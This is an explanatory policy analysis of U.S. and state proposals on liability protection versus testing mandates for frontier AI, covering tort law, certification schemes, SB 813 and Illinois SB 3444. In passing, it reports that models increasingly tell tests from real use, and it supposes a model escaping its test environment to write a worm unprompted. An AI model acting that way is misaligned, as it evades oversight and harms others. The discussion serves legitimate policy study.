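# Conditional Liability Protection versus Direct Testing Mandates for Frontier AI

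## Two ways to get dangerous AI models tested

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and some may be able to help a user make a biological weapon or break into other people's computers. Developers can test their models for such abilities before release. U.S. lawmakers have two main ways to get developers to run these tests and disclose the results.

One way to get dangerous AI models tested is conditional liability protection, also known as a safe harbor or, for short, "the exchange". Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which an injured person enforces with a lawsuit. Under the exchange, a developer that voluntarily tests its models or publishes its findings gets full or partial protection from such lawsuits. The other way is a testing mandate, which requires the developer to test, undergo an audit or disclose, penalizes it for failing to, and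 gives it no legal protection in return. California legislators have tried both. SB 813 would have tied liability protection to private certification, and SB 1047 was a testing mandate that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

A developer can decline the exchange without breaking the law, but it stays exposed to lawsuits like any other company. If it accepts, anyone it later injures loses some or all of their claim against it. A mandate takes away the developer's choice and leaves the injured person's claim unchanged. Other policies exist too. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts responses to harm by AI agents into ordinary lawsuits (the "stick"), immunity in return for audits and disclosure (the "carrot"), and compensation funds that pay victims regardless of fault (the "net").

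### What a dangerous capability test is

A dangerous capability test measures how well a model performs a task that is a step toward serious harm, or how much it helps a person perform one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three methods. Automated tests give the model questions and multi-step tasks; one virology test has 322 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, written by PhD-level virologists. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. A human uplift trial compares people who have access to the model with similar people who do not. In one trial, published in March 2026, novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search.

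Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

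Test results also depend on what kind of attacker the tester assumes. Zhang read the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that some describe the attacker in detail (a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing), while others use only the terms "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Two companies could therefore both truthfully report that they had tested for cyberattack capability, even if they had run quite different tests. Either kind of statute has to specify which tests count or name someone to decide. Most testing so far has been voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

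### How a lawsuit over an AI injury works

Most of these lawsuits fall under tort law, which determines when a person who causes harm must make up for it. The most common tort claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury the law recognizes, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

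*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes an imaginary case that shows how the elements apply to AI. A company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses it to create a computer worm that does millions of dollars in damage. Suppose the owner of some of the ruined machines sues the company.

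Duty is probably the easiest element to establish. Everyone owes a duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. That duty extends to anyone foreseeably at risk, so the owner needs no contract with the developer. To prove breach, the owner has to persuade a jury that the developer's precautions fell short of reasonable care. Expert testimony matters, and so does industry practice. If most other developers test for this kind of misuse and this one did not, courts generally treat that as strong evidence of negligence.

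Causation has two parts. The owner must first show that the damage would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, for example because the criminal could not have built the worm if the model had been unavailable or properly safeguarded. The link must also be close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible, which usually depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. This second part is hard to prove in cases of user misuse, where a customer or other person causes harm by using a model for a wrongful purpose. The modern trend, van der Merwe and colleagues write, is to excuse the developer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have acknowledged that serious misuse is possible. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, and courts could do the same for AI developers.

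Finally, the owner must show an injury for which to claim damages. Ruined machines qualify, but courts are less willing to hear a negligence claim over lost revenue alone. If the owner wins, the court awards compensatory damages, which aim to restore the plaintiff's position. A plaintiff with $3,000 of damaged property would receive $3,000, and one with a bodily injury might also receive money for pain and suffering. In exceptional cases, the court also awards punitive damages to punish particularly egregious behavior, though constitutional and statutory limits may cap them.

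Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was, though the plaintiff still has to prove injury and causation. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and they rarely add to the list. They also apply a version of it to companies that sell defective products, though that version varies by state and often works much like negligence. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

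State courts hear most of these cases because tort law is mostly state law, which judges built up case by case and legislatures later amended. U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* lists personal injury cases among the cases state courts hear, and says those courts are the final authority on their own state's law. According to U.S. Courts' *About U.S. District Courts*, a plaintiff can sue in federal court when the parties come from different states or countries and enough money is at stake. The federal judge still applies state tort law. Ramakrishnan cites a dozen suits over today's general-purpose models, many of them about chatbots that allegedly drove users to suicide or fed their delusions. Plaintiffs filed nine of them in California's state courts and three in federal courts.

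A state legislature can change only its own tort law, so a developer with customers across the country could be shielded from liability in one state and still face a jury in another. Congress could override the tort law of all fifty states at once, if it had the constitutional authority and was willing to intrude on a field traditionally left to the states.

### Before the harm and after it

A lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff, so it starts after something has gone wrong. It can take years, occasionally decades, to reach a final judgment, and the parties settle most viable claims before then. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a suit that had survived a motion to dismiss, along with four related ones, so no jury will decide how much care the companies owed in those cases. Under a testing rule, by contrast, an official who finds that a developer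 skipped a required test can fine it the same week, whether or not the model has hurt anyone.

The prospect of a lawsuit may change a company's conduct long before anyone sues. Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model untested carries a 2 percent chance of a $500 million judgment, an expected cost of $10 million. Testing the model and fixing the problems found would cost $6 million. It would halve the chance of a judgment but not eliminate it, since a jury might still find the precautions inadequate. The developer would be spending $6 million to save $5 million in expected liability, so it skips the tests. If testing and fixes cost $4 million instead, the prospect of a lawsuit would be enough reason to do them.

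Both policies change this calculation. If the law fully protects developers that test from liability, testing also eliminates the remaining $5 million of expected damages, so a developer spends $6 million to save $10 million. A mandate leaves liability unchanged but fines developers that skip the tests, and any expected fine above $1 million makes testing the less expensive choice.

Whether a legislature should want this particular test depends on how much harm there will be for which nobody ever collects damages. The developer's calculation leaves out this harm, which may be large. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

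### Three strengths of protection

Even without a special statute, following the safety rules helps a developer in court. Judges generally treat compliance with regulation as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof of it, and they treat a violation as powerful evidence of negligence. Liability protection makes compliance count for more, and it comes in three strengths:

- Immunity bars the claim, so the court dismisses it without deciding whether the developer was careless.
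- An affirmative defense lets the lawsuit go ahead, but the developer wins if it proves that it met the conditions in the statute.
- A rebuttable presumption has the court start from the assumption that the developer took due care, which the plaintiff can overturn with evidence.

Suppose the developer in the worm case had passed every test the statute listed, but one of its engineers had warned in writing that the model could build worms the tests would miss. Under immunity, no jury would see the warning. Under an affirmative defense, it would matter only if it helped show that the developer had failed one of the defense's conditions. Under a rebuttable presumption, the plaintiff might win because of it.

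Real bills add exceptions and limits that can matter as much as the label. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the Illinois bill SB 3444 would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. Drafters also have to decide which injuries the shield covers, and whether it blocks only negligence claims or strict liability claims too.

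### Who is arguing

Four groups do most of the arguing, and each is divided. The Illinois bill caused an open split among developers and the trade associations that lobby for the industry. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

Safety advocates, who worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, disagree about whether to offer legal protection at all. Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, supported SB 813. *Bill spotlight* (Axios, 2025) reported that Fathom planned to take the idea of voluntary certification in return for protection from some legal risk to several more states. By contrast, Van der Merwe and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, and their co-author Ramakrishnan want legislators to think hard before granting even conditional protection from liability. If forced to choose between regulation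 and tort law, they would probably choose regulation.

Trial lawyers and consumer groups both have reason to preserve injured people's ability to sue, but lawyers paid a share of the award need claims to bring, while consumer groups may care more about rules that prevent injuries. Some lawmakers would go beyond preserving existing claims. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

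Tort scholars disagree first about which kind of liability should apply. Ramakrishnan defends a modified negligence standard and also calls for regulation before harm occurs. An essay in Noema likens developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, and argues for strict liability and punitive damages. Others would treat AI models as products, hold developers responsible for a model's acts much as employers are responsible for their employees' acts, or apply different rules to different kinds of harm.

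## Legal protection in return for private certification

In one form of the exchange, a developer volunteers for inspection by a government-licensed private certifier. If the developer meets the certifier's standards, it receives a certificate that gives it some protection from lawsuits for as long as the certificate is valid. Government officials choose and oversee the certifiers but do not test the models.

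When private third parties certify developers, legislators have to decide what a certificate covers, how long it lasts, and what happens to a developer whose certifier turns out to be careless, as well as how strong the legal protection should be. Their answers have varied a good deal, even between drafts of the same bill.

### Regulatory markets

The idea grew out of "regulatory markets", a proposal that legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described in a 2023 paper. In most regulated industries, one agency writes the rules and enforces them. In a regulatory market, the government licenses several private regulators for the same field. Companies choose one based on cost and efficiency, and can switch later. The private regulators could write requirements, monitor companies and penalize violations much as an agency would, but Hadfield and Clark also expected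 them to invent new methods, some using AI.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, counts Hadfield and Clark's paper among his largest sources of inspiration. Hadfield and Clark wrote that companies "must choose a regulator", so their market is closer to a mandate with a choice of inspector. Ball instead made joining optional and offered developers protection from liability as a reason to join.

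### Ball's framework

Dean Ball published his framework in April 2025, when he was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that later promoted the idea in state legislatures. According to Axios, he has also worked as an AI adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature, ideally Congress, would set up a commission to license certifiers. Its members would be officials with relevant expertise and appointees from outside government, such as academics. Applicants would need technical and legal credibility and would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. The commission would audit each certifier periodically and decide whether to renew its license. Ball would not give it broad power to write rules, to keep it from drifting into other areas of policy. He also wanted it to license several certifiers, so that they would compete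 and some could specialize, for instance in models whose weights anyone can download.

A developer then chooses a certifier or stays under ordinary law. The certifier publishes technical standards for safety and security and audits the developer once a year to confirm that it meets them. The framework regulates the company rather than the individual model because developers now update their models almost weekly, and a rule about one model soon goes out of date.

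Ball leaves the content of the standards almost entirely to the certifiers. He lists work that any system of frontier AI governance should encourage, including making models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), monitoring for illicit requests, publishing information about evaluations and risks, and letting the government test models for national security risks before release. But the statute would not make any of this a condition of protection. A legislature that adopted the framework would grant legal protection before knowing which tests for dangerous capabilities developers would run, or how much of the results anyone outside the certifier would see.

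In return, the certified developer gets a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. If the company in the worm case had a certificate, the owner of the ruined machines could still sue the criminal who misused the company's model, but would ordinarily have no claim against the company.

Ball would leave the company liable if nobody had misused the model, for example if it had escaped from the company's own test environment and written the worm unprompted. He would also leave the company liable for ordinary injuries, such as an employee's fall at headquarters. His safe harbor would not affect liability under statutes such as consumer protection and civil rights laws. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while carrying out an innocent instruction is a harder case, but the safe harbor probably would not apply because the user did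 nothing wrong. It probably would not apply to a chatbot that encourages its user to commit suicide either, although a developer might well argue that the user had misused the chatbot.

Even in cases of misuse, a developer loses the safe harbor if its own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is a much more serious lapse than ordinary carelessness. In the worm case, the owner of the machines could no longer win by proving ordinary negligence, but might use the engineer's written warning to argue that releasing the model anyway was reckless.

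A certifier can also withdraw a developer's protection if the developer stops complying. If the certifier is negligent, for example by ignoring a client's violations, the commission can revoke its license, which ends the protection of every developer it has certified. Ball included this rule to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. In his example, Companies A and B both use a certifier known to be lenient. Company B's poorly supervised models cause a major harm, the commission revokes the certifier's license, and Company A loses its protection too. This risk gives both companies a reason to choose a stricter certifier.

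He concedes that this is a blunt instrument. It also depends on a commission willing to use it. With so few frontier developers, revoking one license could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and commissioners might hesitate to do that over one client's failures.

Ball offered legislators some ways to weaken the protection. They could keep the full safe harbor only for smaller disasters, such as those that cause less than $500 million in property damage, and give developers a rebuttable presumption, or nothing, for larger ones. A neutral party would then have to estimate the damage before any trial. Or they could drop the safe harbor and give certified developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care against all tort claims, not just those about misuse. Ball thought this second option might lead some developers not to take part. By the end of April, California senators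 had voted for a version much like it.

### SB 813 as Fathom first backed it

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. On March 26 he replaced the whole text with a certification scheme. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside organization that promotes it. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and accepts no donations from corporations, including AI developers. But it had a stake in the bill. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the first hearing, reports that Fathom thought only a handful of organizations were qualified to be certifiers and named itself as one.

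The March text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) called the certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. The state Attorney General, rather than a new commission, would designate at least one MRO. Each applicant would have to submit a plan, and the Attorney General would have to decide whether it ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", considering the applicant's independence from the industry and the quality of its staff and methods. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not change it.

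In its plan, each applicant had to explain how it would audit models and applications before and after release to verify that the developer had taken "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage. The plan had to cover several high-impact risks by name: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The applicant also had to say how long a certificate would last, how large a model update would require recertification, how it would protect whistleblowers at certified companies, and what it would do about a developer that stopped complying.

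Like Ball, McNerney left the choice of tests to the certifiers. Developers would disclose incidents and the risks they had detected to the certifier, not directly to the public. The certifier would send the Attorney General and the Legislature an annual report with aggregated results. Outsiders could learn from these reports roughly how certified models performed as a group, but not necessarily how a particular model performed on a particular test.

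A designation lasted three years, after which the certifier could apply again. The Attorney General could revoke it earlier on any of five grounds:

- The certifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The certifier systematically failed to follow its plan.
- A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- A model or application that it had certified caused a significant harm.

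None of these grounds obliged the Attorney General to act, and the only regular information about a certifier would have come from the certifier itself, which would audit its own board, funding and resources each year and report the findings. The bill also had no rule like Ball's to end every client's protection when a certifier lost its designation. An injured person could have argued that an organization without a designation was no longer an MRO, so its certificates gave no protection in court, but a judge would have had to decide.

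The protection was an affirmative defense. A defendant facing a claim for personal injury or property damage would win by showing that the model or application was certified at the time of the plaintiff's injuries. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

An affirmative defense usually depends on facts the two sides can dispute. The main condition for this one was holding a valid certificate, which a defendant could prove with a single document. For that reason, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described the bill as "near total immunity".

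The SB 813 defense was also much broader than what Ball had proposed. His safe harbor covered frontier developers, and only when someone else misused their models. The SB 813 defense covered any AI model or application, with or without misuse, and it protected reckless and grossly negligent defendants as well as careful ones. The defendant did not have to be the developer. The committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified software for its fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on public streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family would have had no claim against the company or the developer.

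Tying the defense to the date of the injury would have led to some odd results. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model in January and gets it certified in May, and a worm that a criminal built with the model ruins someone's machines in June. The defense applies, even though the careless release came months before any certifier looked at the model. Now suppose the criminal builds the worm in June, while the model is certified, but doesn't release it until October, after the certificate has lapsed. The developer has no defense, even if it was doing everything its certifier asked when the criminal misused the model.

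### From a defense to a presumption

McNerney agreed to amend the bill at the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, and the committee approved it by 10 votes to 0. The amended text, which the Senate published on May 1, removed the affirmative defense. Instead, a court would presume that the developer had exercised reasonable care if the model or application was certified at the time of the injury. The plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

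This change would have greatly helped someone suing over a certified model. Evidence of carelessness, such as the engineer's warning, was almost useless against the original defense but could have overcome the presumption.

The presumption would probably have done little for a developer. The plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so presuming reasonable care would barely change the court's starting point. A plaintiff with enough evidence to win would also have had enough to overcome the presumption. A certificate might have helped to get a weak case dismissed early, or made a jury more inclined to give the developer the benefit of the doubt. It would not have helped against a strict liability claim, where the developer's care is irrelevant, whereas the original defense would have blocked those claims too.

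The new text mentioned only developers, so the pedestrian's family could have sued the fleet company under ordinary negligence law, with no presumption in the company's favor. They could also have sued the developer if they had evidence that it had been careless.

Other amendments clarified that certifiers would certify specific models and applications, not companies, which took the bill further from Ball's approach. The Attorney General would also have to set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans and write conflict-of-interest rules, and could charge certifiers fees to cover the costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) says the work might cost the state Department of Justice a significant amount. It also says the presumption might encourage lawsuits that would not otherwise have been brought, which is surprising because the presumption favors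 defendants.

### Supporters and opponents

Groups that usually fight each other opposed the first version. Industry associations objected mainly that its standards were vague and that companies would have too little say in them, while trial lawyers and consumer advocates objected to the legal shield. Apart from Fathom, the only supporters on record were 21 individuals, including academics and civil society experts.

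The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the list was very different by the time the bill passed in August 2026, but by then the bill no longer offered developers any legal protection. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) also names OpenAI as a supporter of the final version.

| Version | Legal protection | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, before amendment | Affirmative defense | Fathom (sponsor), 21 individuals | California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet, Consumer Attorneys of California, California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Children's Advocacy Institute, TechEquity Action |
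| Early August 2026 | None | Fathom (sponsor), Omidyar Network, Little Hoover Commission, AI safety and consumer groups | TechNet, Valley Industry and Commerce Association, California Chamber of Commerce (unless amended) |
| Final, August 30, 2026 | None | Fathom, Anthropic, Encode, OpenAI | Business Software Alliance |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the final bill is therefore not evidence that either company wanted certification in return for immunity. CalMatters also lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Abundance Institute as opponents, and Oakland Privacy, the Secure AI Project and Mothers Against Media Addiction among the supporters. The list has no dates, so any of these groups may have been reacting to a version with or without the shield.

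### Enacted without the shield

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on May 23, 2025, which ended its chances for that year. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a refined version would return in 2026 with changes that included the type of legal protection companies would get.

McNerney rewrote the bill on January 5, 2026, deleting the presumption without adding any other protection. The certifiers became independent verification organizations, or IVOs, and a new state commission, rather than the Attorney General, would designate them. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7. Assembly members reworked it over the summer. They first gave the commission the job of writing safety standards itself, which fiscal staff expected to cost tens of millions of dollars, and then dropped the commission. The Assembly passed the final text 67 to 6 on August 30,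 and the Senate agreed to it 37 to 0. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9. Neither house held a floor vote on a version that gave developers legal protection.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for choosing certifiers and procedures for suspending them. A certifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits that law covers. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a certifier or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the two laws as "new audit requirements".

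Only one sentence about lawsuits remains from the original bargain. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of", the case. In the worm case, the company could present its audit, the owner of the machines could present the engineer's warning, and the jury would weigh the two. Much the same would have happened without SB 813, since courts already treat compliance with safety standards as evidence of reasonable care. California now has a plan for licensing certifiers, but it doesn't require developers to use them and gives developers little legal reason to do so.

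### Fathom's bills in other states

Outside California, states have done more to study the idea than to enact it. Virginia was first, with a law directing its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for independent verification. Fathom (2026) announced on April 13 that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed the bills, SB 384 and HB 797, which passed the two chambers by 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*, if the commission recommends such a framework, it must also consider whether licensing certifiers is feasible and whether a state agency could run the system. Its report was due November 1, 2026. The law does not license any certifiers in the meantime.

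Connecticut's General Assembly passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot program. Fathom says expert certifiers would assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. This differs from Ball's design, in which the certifiers write their own standards and compete over them.

Minnesota's SF 4636 would create an advisory council and a full licensing system for certifiers. The bill resembles those that Fathom has promoted elsewhere. LegiPlex's *Minnesota House Bill HF4544* (2026) records a companion bill introduced in the House on March 23.

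Ohio's bill is the one that kept legal protection in return for certification. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which Representative Mathews introduced with four cosponsors, would create a license for organizations that verify how well developers reduce AI risks. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, a witness for Fathom pointed legislators to a draft provision that would give developers who complete the process a rebuttable presumption in court, the same kind of protection that McNerney had deleted in California. She also expected public school systems and health-care purchasers to prefer certified vendors. If she is right, some developers might seek certification to win customers, regardless of its legal benefits.

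Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list that may be incomplete, included Virginia's study among the AI laws enacted by August 3 but not the bills from Connecticut, Minnesota or Ohio.

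## Legal protection in return for published safety reports

In another version of this exchange, a developer gains protection from some lawsuits just by publishing its own safety rules and a summary of its test results, with no certification. If someone later sues, the developer cites these documents, and a judge decides whether they meet the statute's conditions. That judge may be the first outsider with the power to check whether the company did what it described.

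This scheme costs the state very little, since it needs no commission and no licenses. The public could also learn more about individual models than it would have under SB 813, because each published report covers one named model, while SB 813's certifiers would have sent the state aggregated results. The weakness is that developers set their own standards. A certifier might turn away a company with poor tests, but under this scheme that company gets as much protection as one with good tests unless the statute specifies how good the tests must be.

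Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrow version in June 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer must publish a model card (describing the product's training data, evaluations, limitations and safeguards) and a model specification (the instructions that shape its behavior, including any hidden from users). It must also warn professionals about known failure modes. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The developer loses immunity if it acts recklessly or commits willful misconduct, or if harm results from its failure to update the documents within 30 days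 of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw. If a model gave a doctor the wrong dose for a patient, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer. According to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), professionals should stand behind the advice they give, and the current patchwork of state liability rules discourages investment in AI tools for them. The RISE Act would not affect lawsuits over bioweapons or suicides, where no professional is serving a client, and it does not require any test for dangerous capabilities.

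### Which disasters Illinois SB 3444 covers

Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), specifically for frontier models on February 4, 2026. The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or that has a compute cost above $100 million. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, could earn the protection, whatever their revenue.

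A company would rather be above these thresholds under SB 3444, because only developers above them get the legal protection, whereas it would rather stay below similar thresholds in a testing mandate, because crossing them brings new duties. Under SB 3444, a developer that spent $90 million and used 10^25 operations would remain fully exposed to lawsuits even if it published the same reports as a larger rival.

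The shield covers only "critical harms", and a harm has to pass two tests to qualify. First, it must be big enough: death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. Second, it must have come about in one of two ways:

- The model caused or materially enabled the harm through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
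- The model caused or materially enabled the harm through conduct that involved no meaningful human intervention and would have been a crime if a human had committed it.

The worm case fails both tests because the worm did only millions of dollars in damage and a criminal built and released it. Even if the damage had reached $2 billion, the criminal's role would probably count as meaningful human intervention, so SB 3444 would not protect the developer. The bill would protect the developer if an AI agent working on an innocent task wrote and released the same worm unprompted and it did $2 billion in damage. Ball's framework would reverse both results, since it protects developers when other people misuse their models and leaves them liable when nobody does. The two proposals agree mainly about attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

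Oddly, the size test can make a developer's liability depend on a single death. If a nerve gas attack kills 99 people and seriously injures nobody else, the victims' families can sue the developer for ordinary negligence. If it kills 100 and the developer has published its documents, none of the families can. A court hearing an early case might not yet know the final toll. The bill also doesn't say that the harm must come from a single incident, so a developer might try to add several attacks together to reach 100. To use the protection, the developer would have to accept that its own model had caused or materially enabled a catastrophe. That would be awkward for a company to argue, although the plaintiffs would need to prove much the same thing to win.

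### What a developer has to publish

To earn the protection, a developer publishes two documents. The first is a safety and security protocol, which gives a high-level summary of how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms, what results it would treat as a critical risk, and what safeguards it uses. The protocol also covers cybersecurity, monitoring after release, and how the developer decides that a model needs more assessment. The second is a transparency report, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. The report names the model and summarizes the test results and what the developer did about any risks it found.

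SB 3444 sets no minimum standard for the tests or the safeguards. The protocol must cover "whether and how" the developer will use outside testers, so a developer could write that it will not use any. It must also include an "illustrative summary" of what the developer may do if a model crosses one of its risk thresholds, but the summary does not commit the developer to delaying a release. Developers can redact trade secrets and other proprietary or security-sensitive information without explaining why, whereas the RISE Act would require a written justification for each redaction.

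The bill also requires a developer to have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, but doesn't mention following it afterwards. Suppose a company promises to monitor for users trying to build weapons with its model, then disbands the monitoring team a month after release. The company might still be protected if someone used the model to build a weapon a year later, unless the victims could show that disbanding the team was reckless.

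A developer would not need to publish either document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in critical risks, from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify for the protection by committing to the European Union's safety and security rules for AI models (adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act), or by making an agreement with a U.S. federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, and let the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. The developer would then certify to the Illinois Attorney General that the agreement met these conditions.

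The federal route might produce better information than a company's own report, because government testers could examine the model themselves. But the developer gets its protection by signing the agreement, whatever the testers find.

The bill also treats a developer as compliant if it follows another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. This provision may weaken the case for the bill as an exchange more than any other. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that California and New York both passed frontier safety laws in late 2025. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. If a court found those laws similar enough, a large developer could earn its protection in Illinois with documents it already had to publish elsewhere. Illinois residents would lose their claims against the developer and get no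 additional testing in return.

### Reckless developers

The bill protects a developer that negligently caused the harm, but not one that did so intentionally or recklessly. It apparently also protects a grossly negligent developer, which would lose its protection under Ball's framework. The bill doesn't say who has to prove recklessness. Because of a drafting problem, a developer with a federal agreement counts as having complied with the whole subsection that contains the recklessness exception, so its lawyers could argue that the exception no longer applies. A judge would probably reject that reading.

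Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the law doesn't usually consider the state of mind of a company engaged in highly dangerous activities. She called the bar in SB 3444 very low and expected it to be very hard for plaintiffs to prove that a developer had acted intentionally.

Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, because it generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. In a bioweapon case, plaintiffs could use an engineer's written warning or the transparency report as evidence. If a developer publishes a finding that its model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, then releases the model with weak safeguards, the plaintiffs will quote that finding in court. Knowing this, the company's lawyers might advise it to run less thorough tests or write vaguer summaries,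 and the bill would allow either. A law meant to reward disclosure could therefore make the most important disclosures riskier for the company.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rival bill

Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the sponsor of SB 3444 described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The company testified in favor of the bill. In April 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also told Munis that it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

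Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of U.S. state and local government relations, said good transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That phrase overstates the bill's reach, since the bill covers only critical harms and excludes reckless developers, but it fairly describes what a careless developer would get after a large enough disaster. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

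In May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path toward national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

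Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of the bill. SB 3444 doesn't require developers to publish anything; publication is only a condition for receiving liability protection. The links to European rules and federal agreements fit her account of harmonization, but they too are only ways to qualify for that protection. Without the safe harbor, the bill would change almost nothing about what developers have to do.

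Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which was a testing mandate. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed it on February 3, the day before Cunningham filed his. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* is the text of HB 4705, a House bill with the same title and official summary. It would apply to frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and would require them to:

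- publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days
- hold back any model that would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

Like SB 3444, HB 4705 asks developers for documents explaining how they set risk thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside testers and secure their models. Under HB 4705, the Attorney General could sue a company that ignores this requirement for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while under SB 3444 the company would only miss out on the legal protection. HB 4705 also has a lower threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and requires the harm to arise from a single incident.

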